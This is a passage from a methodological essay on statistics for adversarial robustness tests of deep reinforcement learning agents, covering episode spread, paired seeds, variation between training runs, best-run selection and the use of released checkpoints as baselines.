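A strict stopping rule only partly explains the low returns. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) tested agents that had to take over from another agent mid-episode, and in one check it kept the simulation running after MuJoCo would have declared a failure. Most of the failed episodes still had no chance of a high score. Even without an attack, *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that single evaluations on Hopper fell into two clusters for every variant it compared, so its learning curves average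 five evaluations at a time.

If an agent earns a low return in some episodes and a return d points higher in a fraction p of them, the standard deviation is approximately

s = d · √( p(1 − p) )

The number after "±" is largest when half of the episodes fail, and zero when all or none do. A small number can therefore mean that the agent fails in nearly every episode. In the 2020 tests on Walker2d, the Robust Sarsa attack reduced vanilla PPO's score from 4619.5 ± 38.2 to 913.7 ± 54.3, so it did about equal damage in every episode. The score of the more robust SA-PPO agent fell from 4911.8 ± 188.9 to 2468.4 ± 1205 under its worst attack. The larger spread probably means that the attack did far more damage in some episodes than in others.

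Sometimes the second number exceeds the average. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists a return of 997 ± 1152 for an SA agent on Walker2d under PA-AD. If 1152 is the standard deviation over episodes, a bell-shaped distribution would put nearly a fifth of the returns below zero, many of them far below. But the lowest Walker2d average in the 2020 table is only −114.5, for an agent that had barely learned to walk. The returns are more likely to be lopsided, with many poor episodes and a few good ones.

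Very different agents can have a score of 2468 ± 1205. For example, two invented agents could both get this score over 50 episodes each. Agent A earns 1263 in 25 episodes and 3673 in the other 25. Agent B earns 1866 in 40 episodes and 4878 in the other ten, which is about what the real SA-PPO agent earns without an attack.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2468 | 2468 |
| Standard deviation (approximate) | 1205 | 1205 |
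| Median | 2468 | 1866 |
| Interquartile mean | 2468 | 1866 |
| 10th percentile | 1263 | 1866 |
| Episodes above 4000 | 0% | 20% |

The median, or middle return, shows that a typical episode for agent B scores well below the average, but the median can be unstable when the clusters are nearly equal in size. Agent A's median lies in the empty gap between its clusters and would have dropped to 1263 if one more episode had failed.

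The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for combining training runs across many tasks, because a few extreme scores cannot dominate it and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. Its resistance to extremes is also a weakness for attacked episodes, because an agent that collapses in a fifth of them can have the same interquartile mean as one that never collapses, and those collapses may be what the test was meant to measure.

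Low quantiles measure those failures directly. The 10th percentile is the return that about nine in ten episodes exceed, and by this measure agent B is better than agent A. Estimating low quantiles takes many episodes, because only about five of 50 returns lie below the 10th percentile. With 50 episodes, a rough 95 per cent interval for the 10th percentile runs from the second-lowest return to the tenth-lowest. These quantiles describe episodes under one fixed attacker. Andam and colleagues examine the worst results across many attackers, which also depend on which attackers the researchers tried.

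A plot of all the returns avoids having to choose one summary. For tasks and training runs, Agarwal and colleagues plot the share of results above each possible score τ. The same plot works for episodes:

F(τ) = share of episodes with a return above τ

If the returns form two clusters, the curve drops steeply at each cluster and is flat between them. If no return is negative, the area under the curve equals the average return. When one agent's curve is never below another's, the first agent is at least as good at every quantile. When the curves cross, as they do for agents A and B, the ranking depends on whether the user cares more about avoiding bad episodes or getting good ones.

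*RLDISCOVER* contains an example, although its results come from training runs. In MountainCar, a car must climb out of a valley, and a return of −200 means that it failed. Ten runs of an evolved algorithm averaged −144.9, with a standard deviation of about 30. One standard deviation above the average is better than the best run, which scored −120.6. It would be just as short and much clearer to say that eight runs succeeded, averaging −131, and two failed. The baseline scored −200 in all ten runs, so the improvement is real despite the two failures.

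### Playing both agents on the same episodes

Two agents can look different because one of them happened to get easier episodes. To reduce this effect, researchers can give both agents the same list of episode seeds and compare their returns seed by seed. If X and Y are the two agents' returns on the same seed, then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when both agents tend to do well on the same seeds. Here is an invented example with five seeds:

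| Seed | Agent X | Agent Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3200 | 3000 | 200 |
| 2 | 1100 | 1000 | 100 |
| 3 | 2900 | 2600 | 300 |
| 4 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 5 | 2100 | 1800 | 300 |
| Average | 2000 | 1800 | 200 |

The variances are 1,190,000 and 1,040,000, and the covariance is 1,110,000. If the returns had come from unrelated episodes, the variance of the difference would be 2,230,000, and the standard error of the 200-point gap would be 668. Pairing reduces the variance to 2,230,000 − 2 × 1,110,000 = 10,000 and the standard error to 45. The average gap is the same either way, but only the paired comparison shows that agent X is reliably better.

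The returns of real agents rarely match so closely. If both agents' returns have the same standard deviation and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). Pairing therefore reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of episodes would when ρ = 0.5, and as much as running five times as many episodes would when ρ = 0.8.

High correlations do occur in some simulations. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 shared seeds, and found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis treated the runs as independent. Each seed also controlled the training, and Sharma suggests that this tended to lead both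 versions to the same kind of economy. The scores of two agents that have already been trained may be much less correlated when the agents share only an episode seed.

The benefit depends on how long the episodes stay alike. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) describe the problem for disease models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Two simulations with the same seed start out identical, but once one uses a random number that the other does not, every later random event can differ, and the correlation fades quickly.

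On MuJoCo, sharing a seed starts both robots in the same position, but their policies then choose different forces and the robots soon move differently. Pairing will still help if some starting positions are hard for every agent, but the small random changes in Hopper's start may not create such positions. Pairing looks more promising on ProcGen, because a difficult level may trouble both agents. With sticky actions on Atari, the emulator can repeat an action at the same step for both agents, but only one of them may be in danger at that step.

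Even these shared events can stop matching if the environment, the agent and the attack all draw from one random number generator, because an attack that draws extra numbers would change when later sticky actions occur. *Contextual Chain* (2026), a simulation study of computer networks, had this problem because its scheduling policies used different amounts of randomness, and solved it by giving each source of chance its own stream of random numbers. Klein and colleagues go further and tie each draw to a particular decision and time step, which cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold in some applications. A robustness test could simply start with separate generators for the environment, the agent and the attack, although these cannot stop the agents from reaching different states.

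Pairing takes almost no extra work, because the seed formula of Mohan and colleagues already gives every defence the same episode seeds. Researchers need to keep each episode's return and analyse the differences. If the correlation is zero, the standard error is about the same as with independent episodes, and only a negative correlation makes it larger. One way to analyse the differences is the paired bootstrap, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. It randomly resamples the differences with replacement thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting averages as the interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) applies the same approach to 50 shared training seeds.

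Readers of a published table usually cannot do this, because the table gives only an average and a "±" for each agent, not the covariance. The standard error of 2100 for the RoadRunner gap was calculated with a covariance of zero. If Oikarinen and colleagues used the same seeds for both agents, the true figure could be smaller, but even a perfect correlation would only reduce it to 1753 − 1148 = 605, which is still about four times the gap of 145 points.

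## Does one trained agent stand for its method?

In the 2020 results on Hopper, the SGLD version of SA-PPO has a worst attacked return of 1403.3, and the convex relaxation version has 1224.2. The gap of 179 points is about 17 times its standard error, so there is little doubt that the SGLD agent did better in the tests. It is far less clear which version of the method is better, because each score comes from a single training run, and a second run with a new seed might change it by more than 179 points.

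### Same code, different agents

Two runs of the same code can differ in their initial weights and exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists the order of the training examples and tiny inconsistencies in a graphics processor's arithmetic as sources of variation. Training can magnify these differences because networks with slightly different weights reach different states and learn from different experience, which can make the networks differ even more. For example, two agents trained on Hopper may learn different ways of hopping.

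Their natural returns may still be similar, because ordinary training rewards any gait that moves the robot forward quickly, whether or not it also survives false observations. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tracked a training run of ATLA on Hopper. After 20 per cent of training, the agent had a natural return of 3440 but only 716 under the Robust Sarsa attack. At the end, its natural return was 3291 and its attacked return was 2244. These are two stages of one run, not two seeds, but they show that agents about equally good at the task can differ threefold in robustness.

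Gaits can differ even among robust agents. In Walker2d, Liang and colleagues recorded a PA-ATLA agent jumping forward on one leg and a WocaR-RL agent walking with its body lowered. These agents were trained with different methods, but different seeds of one method could also lead to different gaits, each with its own weak points.

### The arithmetic of agents and episodes

Suppose researchers train n agents with one method and test each of them over m episodes. The return of agent i in episode j is

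xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the method's true average, aᵢ is the distance between agent i's own average and μ, and eᵢⱼ is the distance between one episode's return and that agent's average. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the aᵢ (the spread between agents) and σ_w the standard deviation of the eᵢⱼ (the spread within an agent). If all of these are independent, then

variance of the overall average = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

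The number of episodes, m, appears only in the second term, so with one agent the first term stays at σ_b² however large m is.

Suppose σ_b = 800 and σ_w = 1200. The value for σ_w is close to the SA-PPO agent's 1205 on Walker2d. The tables of results do not include σ_b, so 800 is an invented value.

| Agents | Episodes per agent | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 818 |
| 1 | 5000 | 800 |
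| 5 | 50 | 366 |
| 21 | 50 | 178 |

A reader of a table with one agent and 50 episodes would calculate a standard error of 1200/√50, or about 170. This is correct for the agent but nearly five times too small for the method.

An error of this size can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose method A's true average score is 500 points higher than method B's, and the scores follow a bell curve. If researchers train one agent with each method, B's agent will score higher about a third of the time. With five agents each, B's average will be higher about 17 per cent of the time, and with 21 agents each, about 2 per cent.

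Training several agents helps only if the analysis keeps them apart. Treating five agents with 50 episodes each as 250 independent results would give a standard error of about 91, a quarter of the true 366. The safe procedure is to average each agent's episodes first and then treat the five averages as five results. Their standard deviation, s_A, also provides an estimate of the spread between agents:

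σ_b² ≈ s_A² − σ_w²/m

With a single agent there is no s_A, so a reader cannot tell whether σ_b is 80 or 800.

### How to divide a computing budget

More agents cost more computing time. If a training run costs c_r and an evaluation episode costs c_e, the whole experiment costs n(c_r + m·c_e). Multiplying this cost by the variance removes n:

cost × variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_r + m·c_e) = σ_b²c_r + σ_w²c_e + m·σ_b²c_e + σ_w²c_r/m

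The first two terms do not depend on m. The third rises with m and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √( c_r σ_w² / (c_e σ_b²) )

More episodes per agent make sense when training takes a lot of compute or an agent's returns vary a lot, and fewer make sense when agents differ greatly from one another.

Liang and colleagues needed 3.0 hours to train an SA-PPO agent on Hopper. If an attacked episode takes ten seconds, which is a guess, a training run takes as long as 1080 episodes and the formula gives m ≈ 49, so the customary 50 episodes would be about right. The exact number matters little. For the same total computing time, using 20 episodes per agent would raise the variance by under 4 per cent, and using 200 would raise it by about 10 per cent.

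The number of agents matters much more than the number of episodes. Five agents with 50 episodes each would take nearly 16 hours and give a standard error of 366. Spending the same time on one agent would allow about 4,570 episodes, but the standard error would be 800.

Learned attackers change the calculation, because each new agent needs its own. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers and reported the result of the strongest. A PA-AD attacker took an average of 1.43 hours to train on Hopper, so 50 take about 72 hours. Training a PA-ATLA agent on the same task took only 5.2 hours in Liang and colleagues' tests, which used a different graphics card. Including the attackers in c_r raises the best m to about 250, and each further agent then takes about 77 hours. Many groups can train 20 agents but may not have enough compute to attack them all at full strength.

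### Which agent gets into the table?

The main robustness papers trained more agents than their tables show.

| Paper | Results | Training runs | What the paper shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Vanilla PPO and SA-PPO, box plots | At least 15 | Median, quartiles and extremes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA-DDPG | 11 | Median agent |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | ATLA and baselines | 21 | Median agent |
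| Sun and colleagues | PA-ATLA | 21 | Agent with "medium robustness" |
| Liang and colleagues | WocaR-RL and baselines | 30 | Agents with "medium performance" |

The box plots are the most direct evidence about methods. Zhang and colleagues report that SA-PPO's worst attacked returns had a higher median and higher quartiles than vanilla PPO's, so its advantage did not depend on one lucky run. The number of agents is slightly uncertain because the caption mentions both "at least 15 agents" and 30.

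The 2021 paper describes its selection rule in the most detail. Zhang and colleagues attacked all 21 agents with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa. They ranked the agents by their lowest return and kept the middle one. They ran the learned attack only on this agent, training 100 to 200 attackers. Doing the same for all 21 agents would have required 2,100 to 4,200 attackers.

A weakness of this shortcut is that the median agent under the four weaker attacks may not be the median under the learned one. In their full table, the learned attack sometimes did no more damage than the weaker ones, but on HalfCheetah it cut the score of an undefended PPO agent with memory from 2899 to −886. If agents trained with the same method also differ in how much more damage the learned attack does, it could change the ranking of the 21 agents.

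The later papers are less specific. The terms "medium robustness" and "medium performance" do not specify which attacks determined the ranking, and a set of 30 agents has two in the middle, so "medium" does not identify a single agent. Liang and colleagues also report 20 seeds for their learning curves and ten for their main Atari table. The "±" in that table is a standard deviation over 50 episodes, and the caption does not explain how each row was obtained from ten agents.

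Some rows may not follow these rules. Sun and colleagues' vanilla PPO agent is a released checkpoint, so it is a single agent. Liang and colleagues' ATLA row for Hopper matches the 2021 averages and standard deviations to the last printed digit. Training 30 new agents would almost certainly not produce identical figures.

### What the median agent protects against, and what it hides

Reporting the median agent protects a comparison from lucky and unlucky seeds, because a few of the 21 runs can fail completely without moving the median far. If the agents' true averages follow a bell curve with σ_b = 800, the median of 21 has a standard error of about 219, compared with 800 for an agent picked at random. The average of all 21 would be a little more precise, at 175, but the median agent is a single trained network that researchers can release and others can attack again.

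However, the number after "±" still describes only that agent's episodes. In the 2021 table, ATLA with memory scores 1224 ± 191 on Hopper, and adding SA regularisation raises this to 1772 ± 802. If we count only the variance between episodes, the gap of 548 is 4.7 times its standard error. If σ_b were 800 for both versions, the uncertainty in the two medians would reduce that ratio to about 1.7, which is weak evidence. SA regularisation also raised the worst attacked return by 2321 points on HalfCheetah and 3049 on Ant, and variation between seeds would be hard put to explain gaps that large. It made almost no difference on Walker2d.

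A median can also hide frequent failures. Two methods could each produce 21 agents with a median score of 2000. All the first method's agents might score between 1800 and 2200, while 11 of the second method's agents score 2000 or slightly more and the other ten collapse to 300. The two methods would look the same in a table of medians, but an engineer who trains one agent with the second method has nearly an even chance of getting a useless one.

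Reporting two more scores would show the difference. The interval from the sixth-lowest to the sixth-highest score of 21 agents contains the method's true median about 97 per cent of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the unreliable method, the lower score would be 300. Zhang and colleagues had already trained and ranked their 21 agents, so they could have reported these two scores for the four weaker attacks without any more computing.

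### Reporting the best run

Zhang and colleagues stress that their 2021 results are "not from the best runs". Reporting the best run would inflate a method's score, and the inflation would grow with the number of runs. If agents' scores are normally distributed with σ_b = 800, the best of five agents is on average 930 points above the method's true average, the best of ten 1230, and the best of 30 more than 1600. A paper that compared its best run out of ten with a rival's median agent could therefore report a lead of about 1200 points even if the two methods were equally good.

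Best-run selection favours groups with more computing power, since every extra run is another chance of a high score. Extra runs make a median more stable but do not raise it. Best-run selection also favours erratic methods. If two methods have the same average score but one has twice the spread between agents, its best run can be expected to exceed that average by twice as much.

In robustness tests, an agent can also rank first because the search failed to find a strong attack against it. The more agents a group can choose from, the more likely it is to pick one whose weakness the search missed.

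Keeping the best run is sensible for an engineer who wants one good agent to install. The method under test is then "train ten agents and keep the best", so for a fair comparison the competing method should also get ten runs. Each chosen agent should then be tested on new episodes and against newly trained attackers, because the scores used to pick it are likely to overstate its performance.

Choosing settings by their results also inflates scores slightly, though much less than choosing the best agent. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 SA-PPO agents at each penalty weight and kept the weight whose median agent had the highest return under its most damaging attack. If six weights were equally good and each median had a standard error of 219, the highest median would be about 280 points too high on average. Training and evaluating a new set of agents at the chosen weight would remove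 this bias.

### From single scores to intervals

Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that papers in the wider field of reinforcement learning commonly ranked algorithms by one average or median score across many tasks, based on a handful of training runs. They called these scores point estimates because they are reported without a range of uncertainty. In a case study on Atari games, they found that conclusions drawn from point estimates alone could differ substantially from those of a fuller statistical analysis.

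They proposed intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples scores as the paired bootstrap does, but separately for each task. If a method has five agents on each of four tasks, every repetition draws five scores with replacement from each task and calculates the overall score from the resulting 20. Returns on different tasks need a common scale first, because a good return on Ant differs from a good return on Hopper.

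Combining tasks makes the method useful with few runs per task. On a single task, its intervals can be far too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues warn of this with three runs. With one task and three agents, the chance of drawing the lowest score three times is 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. A 95 per cent interval cuts off only 2.5 per cent at each end, so the interval for the average runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the true average, all three land on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the "95 per cent" interval contains the true average only 75 per cent of the time.

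Other researchers took up these tools. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) resamples its results 200,000 times to show how often each algorithm would rank first, second and so on. It also reports an "optimality gap", which it describes as the proportion of runs that miss a minimum score. In robustness comparisons, that measure would reveal frequent collapses among a method's agents, which a median can hide.

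*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but advises researchers to look at the distribution first. A Student's t interval can be more informative if the scores suit it. The guide's example has 30 runs. With only three or five agents on one task, the t interval is safer if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, because its larger multiplier allows for a poorly estimated spread. If the scores fall into two clusters, neither interval is reliable, and it is better to report every agent's score.

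As of August 2026, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that a result from one seed "is an anecdote" and warns about making many comparisons at once. Liang and colleagues compare WocaR-RL with five other agents on four MuJoCo tasks, which makes 20 comparisons for each attack. If there were no real differences, a 5 per cent test would still produce one false difference on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by 20, so each comparison would have to pass at 0.25 per cent. That requires more trained agents per method or larger differences between methods.

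### How often papers examine the variation between runs

Many papers in a neighbouring field still do not follow this advice. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, for example to detect intruders or defend a network. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security.)

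| Treatment of variation between training runs | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of multiple runs | 38 | 57.6% |
| Partial consideration | 6 | 9.1% |
| Multiple runs with an analysis of variance | 22 | 33.3% |

Two reviewers classified each paper independently and chose the more favourable category where the evidence was ambiguous, so the count is, if anything, lenient. The count does not cover the literature on observation attacks, because the review excluded research on the security of reinforcement-learning agents themselves. The main papers on SA-PPO, ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL all used repeated training runs and would probably compare well with most of the 66. Their weakness is that their tables show little of the variation between those runs.

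McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Five is a low minimum, because with σ_b = 800 and 50 episodes per agent, a 95 per cent t interval from five agents would extend about 1000 points either side of the average.

Even 20 runs can be too few to settle whether a moderate difference is real, as one of McFadden and colleagues' own experiments shows. They trained an agent to search websites for a common type of security flaw, using two versions of the information it receives. Over 20 runs each, the original version found 75.2 per cent of the flaws (95 per cent interval 59.4 to 90.9) and the revised version found 85.3 per cent (76.7 to 94.0). If these are t intervals, the original version's results had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points between runs, so a single run could have given a result far from the average. McFadden and colleagues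 describe the improvement as significant, but if the two sets of runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about −7 to +28 points, so the revision may not have helped.

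## What does using a published checkpoint as the baseline do to a comparison?

To compare its own defence with others, a group can copy a published score, test a released checkpoint, retrain a rival method, or start every method, including its own, from the same partly trained agent. Oikarinen and colleagues did all four in their paper on RADIAL. They copied the scores of a defence called RS-DQN, tested vanilla DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released, retrained SA-PPO with its original code, and started training RADIAL-DQN from the released vanilla agents.

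### What each kind of baseline holds equal

| Baseline | Same for both methods | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| Copied score | The task and, at best, the budget | Attack, episodes, game settings, training, choice of agent |
| Released checkpoint | Attack, episodes, game settings | Training length, training budget, network, number of agents and how the authors chose them |
| Retrained method | All of these, if the new group wishes | How well the group codes and tunes each method |
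| Shared starting checkpoint | Starting weights, network, usually the length of the remaining training | Settings of the remaining training, and how well the starting point suits each method |

A released file usually holds one agent per task, so beating it is only weak evidence about the method behind it.

### A copied row

RS-DQN is a 2019 defence by Fischer and colleagues that trains a separate "student" network to choose the actions. Oikarinen and colleagues could only copy its scores, because its authors had released neither code nor models. Their table gives these average returns without an attack and under PGD with a budget of 1/255:

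| Game | RS-DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 238.7, attacked 190.7 | 1237.6, attacked 1237.0 | 1349.5, attacked 1349.5 |
| Freeway | 32.9, attacked 32.5 | 30.0, attacked 30.0 | 33.2, attacked 33.4 |
| Pong | 19.7, attacked 18.1 | 21.0, attacked 21.0 | 21.0, attacked 21.0 |
| RoadRunner | 12,107, attacked 5753 | 45,870, attacked 44,300 | 44,495, attacked 44,445 |

RS-DQN faced four-step PGD, while the other agents faced ten-step PGD, which usually does more damage. RS-DQN still came last on BankHeist, Pong and RoadRunner, and a stronger attack would be unlikely to improve its rank. On Freeway, it scored higher than SA-DQN, whose score of 30.0 comes with a proof that no attack within the budget could have changed its actions. Ten steps might have pushed RS-DQN below 30, so we can't tell which of the two would score higher under the same attack.

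RADIAL-DQN outscores RS-DQN on BankHeist by 1159 points under attack and by 1111 points without one, so most of the gap exists even without an attack. The defence may have lowered RS-DQN's natural return, or Fischer and colleagues may have started with a weaker DQN agent or used different game settings. Testing their undefended agent would help separate these explanations, but copying a published score does not provide that test.

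The RS-DQN row also has no "±". All eight of its scores are consistent with an average over 15 episodes (18.13, for example, is 272 divided by 15), so RS-DQN may have been tested on fewer episodes than the 20 that the other agents played. The row is blank at 3/255 and 5/255, the budgets at which RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN differ most on RoadRunner, so RS-DQN can't be compared with them there.

### The case for released checkpoints

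The inventors of a defence know how to tune it and want it to do well. A later group that tests their released agent cannot weaken the baseline by stopping its training early, choosing poor settings or making a mistake in the code.

Other researchers can also attack the same agent again. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, did this with the released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents. On BankHeist at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN had scored 1182.5 and SA-DQN 1130.0 in the ten-step test by Oikarinen and colleagues. Wu and Vorobeychik tried four attacks and reported the lowest return. SA-DQN still scored 1126.0, but RADIAL-DQN fell to 581.5. Both agents' natural returns match across the two papers, as they should for the same files, so the reversal must come from the attacks. If Wu and Vorobeychik had retrained the two methods, the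 retraining could also have explained the reversal.

Published checkpoints also save a lot of computing. Li and colleagues needed about 27 hours to train SA-DQN, 12 for RADIAL-DQN and 20 for WocaR-DQN. At those rates, training five agents per method on each of four games would take one machine 1180 hours, or about seven weeks. Without the checkpoints, a small group might leave out the baselines or train them too briefly.

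### What else comes in the file

Whoever downloads a checkpoint also takes on decisions that its authors made for their own purposes. The most consequential may be the budget at which the agent trained. Li and colleagues trained RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN on RoadRunner at different budgets, then attacked all the agents with PGD at 5/255:

| Training budget | RADIAL-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23,248 | 15,592 |
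| 5/255 | 34,826 | 39,235 |

RADIAL-DQN leads by 7,656 points when both train at 1/255, and CAR-DQN leads by 4,409 when both train at 5/255. If a new paper trained CAR-DQN at 5/255 but downloaded a RADIAL-DQN agent trained at 1/255, CAR-DQN would lead by 15,987 points. That lead would shrink by 72 per cent if RADIAL-DQN also trained at 5/255. Each result comes from a single agent, so the exact share is uncertain. It is unsurprising that the smaller training budget puts RADIAL-DQN at a disadvantage, since an agent that hasn't trained on large perturbations has had no chance to learn to resist them.

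A baseline checkpoint could also look robust because of its network, even if its defence contributes nothing. Oikarinen and colleagues trained an undefended agent with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly, and it kept 31,040 of its 34,420 points on RoadRunner under PGD at 1/255, while an undefended DQN agent fell from 43,390 to zero. They suggest that A3C held up better because its network contains pooling layers that dampen small changes to the image and because its training involves more randomness.

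Two agents may also scale their observations differently. In the ProcGen code for RADIAL-PPO, pixel values run from 0 to 255 when the attack computes its changes, while the Atari code uses 0 to 1. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore had to multiply the step size of one of their attacks by about 255. A tester who overlooked this could apply a perturbation 255 times too small and conclude that the agent was almost invulnerable. The mismatch is harder to spot on MuJoCo, because each agent divides its observations by a spread estimated during its own training. If that spread is 2 for one agent's joint speed and 1 for another's, a budget of 0.075 lets the attacker shift the first agent's reading by 0.15 and the second's by 0.075.

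Sometimes the environments used for different defences do not match. Li and colleagues wrote their own version of WocaR-DQN because its official code prepares the Atari games differently from the code for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. An agent that learned with one preparation may do badly with the other, even without an attack.

Training length raises a similar problem. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their MuJoCo agents for about 4.1 million steps, roughly twice as long as Zhang and colleagues had trained SA-PPO on Walker2d and Hopper. RADIAL-PPO would therefore have had an advantage over the released SA-PPO checkpoints that was unrelated to its loss function. Oikarinen and colleagues instead retrained SA-PPO for the longer period, which removed this difference but made the quality of the baseline depend on their own training.

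### A new method that starts where the baseline stopped

Several of these differences combine in Wu and Vorobeychik's method, BCL, a form of curriculum learning, in which an agent meets easy training conditions before harder ones. BCL raises the training budget in steps of 1/255. At each level it can train several agents from the best one so far, then continue from the best of those. Most versions start from a released RADIAL-DQN agent, which is also one of the baselines BCL is compared with.

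Wu and Vorobeychik tested released checkpoints of vanilla DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. They ran their own methods three times each, reporting the median run in the main table and every run in an appendix. "To ensure a fair comparison", they gave each training run 4.5 million frames, the same as RADIAL-DQN's robust training. But their method, BCL, consists of many such runs. The most thorough version used 66 runs on Pong (three at each of 22 budget levels), or 297 million frames, and 36 runs on RoadRunner. A version that skips levels the agent can already handle needed about 19 runs on Pong and 20 on RoadRunner.

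The tests also favour BCL over the downloaded agents. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN trained with an attack budget of 1/255, while the smallest budget in the main table is 5/255. On Pong the smallest is 10/255, where both released agents lose every point and score −21.0. The two versions of BCL that train on attacked images scored at least 20.1 in all three runs, even at 25/255. A gap that spans nearly the whole scoring range cannot be due to a lucky seed. It shows that an agent can learn to withstand much larger perturbations on Pong, but not how well SA-DQN or RADIAL-DQN would have done if trained with the same attack budgets and for the same amount of training.

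For RADIAL, the paper contains most of the missing comparison. Wu and Vorobeychik also continued RADIAL's training through a plain curriculum, with one run at each level and no selection among runs. On BankHeist the returns were:

| Agent | No attack | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, released file | 1349.5 | 581.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RADIAL with a plain curriculum, median run | 1272.0 | 1168.0 | 59.5 | 9.0 |
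| RADIAL with BCL, median run | 1225.5 | 1225.5 | 1223.5 | 228.5 |

At 5/255, BCL scores 644 points more than the released checkpoint, and the plain curriculum alone accounts for 586.5 of them. Most of the lead therefore comes from further training at larger budgets, which RADIAL could also have done. At 10/255, the three plain runs scored 1243.0, 59.5 and 198.5, while the three BCL runs scored 1223.5, 1200.5 and 1161.0. Only one plain run did as well as the BCL runs, so BCL's repeated runs seem to make success more reliable. A comparison with only the released checkpoint would not have shown this.

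For both RADIAL curricula, the table reports the best agent from any point in the curriculum. Wu and Vorobeychik did the same for a baseline curriculum without RADIAL's loss, because its final agent was very poor and they wanted "the strongest benchmark". Selection can thus help a baseline as well as a new method. It wasn't possible for the released agents, since each came as a single finished file.

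### One fixed agent against a median or a best run

How much can selection matter when the methods are equally good? Suppose that both produce agents whose true scores come from the same distribution, and that the tests are long enough to measure each agent exactly. The new method then wins with these probabilities:

| Agent in the released file | New method reports one random run | Median of three | Best of three | Best of ten |
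|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random run | 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| Median of 21 runs | 50% | 50% | 86% | 99.6% |
| Best of ten runs | 9% | 4% | 23% | 50% |

If two methods have the same score distribution and one random baseline agent is compared with the best of three new agents, each of the four agents is equally likely to score highest. Three of them belong to the new method, so it wins three times in four. With n new agents, it wins with probability n/(n + 1). This holds even if the scores are not normally distributed.

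Using a median agent as the baseline protects against an unfair comparison less than one might expect. A median agent is rarely very bad or very good, and the best of ten new agents will almost always beat it. The ATLA agents that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 were medians of 21 runs, so a later paper should compare its own median agent with them.

Selection can work against the new method too. If the released file holds the best of ten runs, a group that reports the median of three runs of an equally good method will beat it in only one comparison in 26. A careful group could then abandon a promising defence because it chose its agent more honestly than its rivals did.

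Even the 50 per cent for a random baseline describes the situation only before the authors release their file. Afterwards, the agent in it is fixed. Suppose it is better than only 20 per cent of the agents that its method produces. The median of three runs of an equally good new method beats it if at least two of the three are better:

3 · 0.8² · 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896

The new method therefore wins about 90 per cent of the time. If the file instead holds an agent better than 80 per cent of those from other training runs of the same defence, the new method wins about 10 per cent of the time. Every paper that uses the file compares its method with the same agent, so ten papers could each report a win over the old defence because of one unlucky training run in the original laboratory. If each paper retrained the defence, good and bad luck would tend to balance out across papers.

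A single published checkpoint can be very unrepresentative of the method that produced it. In three plain curriculum runs with RADIAL on Pong, Wu and Vorobeychik's agents scored 21.0, −20.6 and −21.0 at 10/255. If Wu and Vorobeychik had released just one of these at random, later researchers would have had a baseline that scored either the maximum or close to the minimum. Runs of the original SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN may vary much less at the perturbation budget they were trained for, but one checkpoint per game is not enough to tell.

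A group with little computing power can still reduce the imbalance. It can test the released agent as a fixed reference and show all of its own runs beside it, so readers can see whether every run beats the released agent or only some do. Retraining the closest competing defence three to five times would show whether its released agent is typical. If the retrained agents do much worse than the released one, the group may have made a mistake, or the authors may have released an unusually good agent.

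### Starting every method from the same checkpoint

Li and colleagues used released files in a more controlled way. They started SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN, WocaR-DQN and their own CAR-DQN from the same vanilla DQN agent, which Zhang and colleagues had trained for 6 million steps and released, and trained each for another 4.5 million steps. For CAR-DQN, they raised the perturbation budget from zero to 1/255 over the first 4 million steps and held it there for the last half million, following the schedule in the earlier papers.

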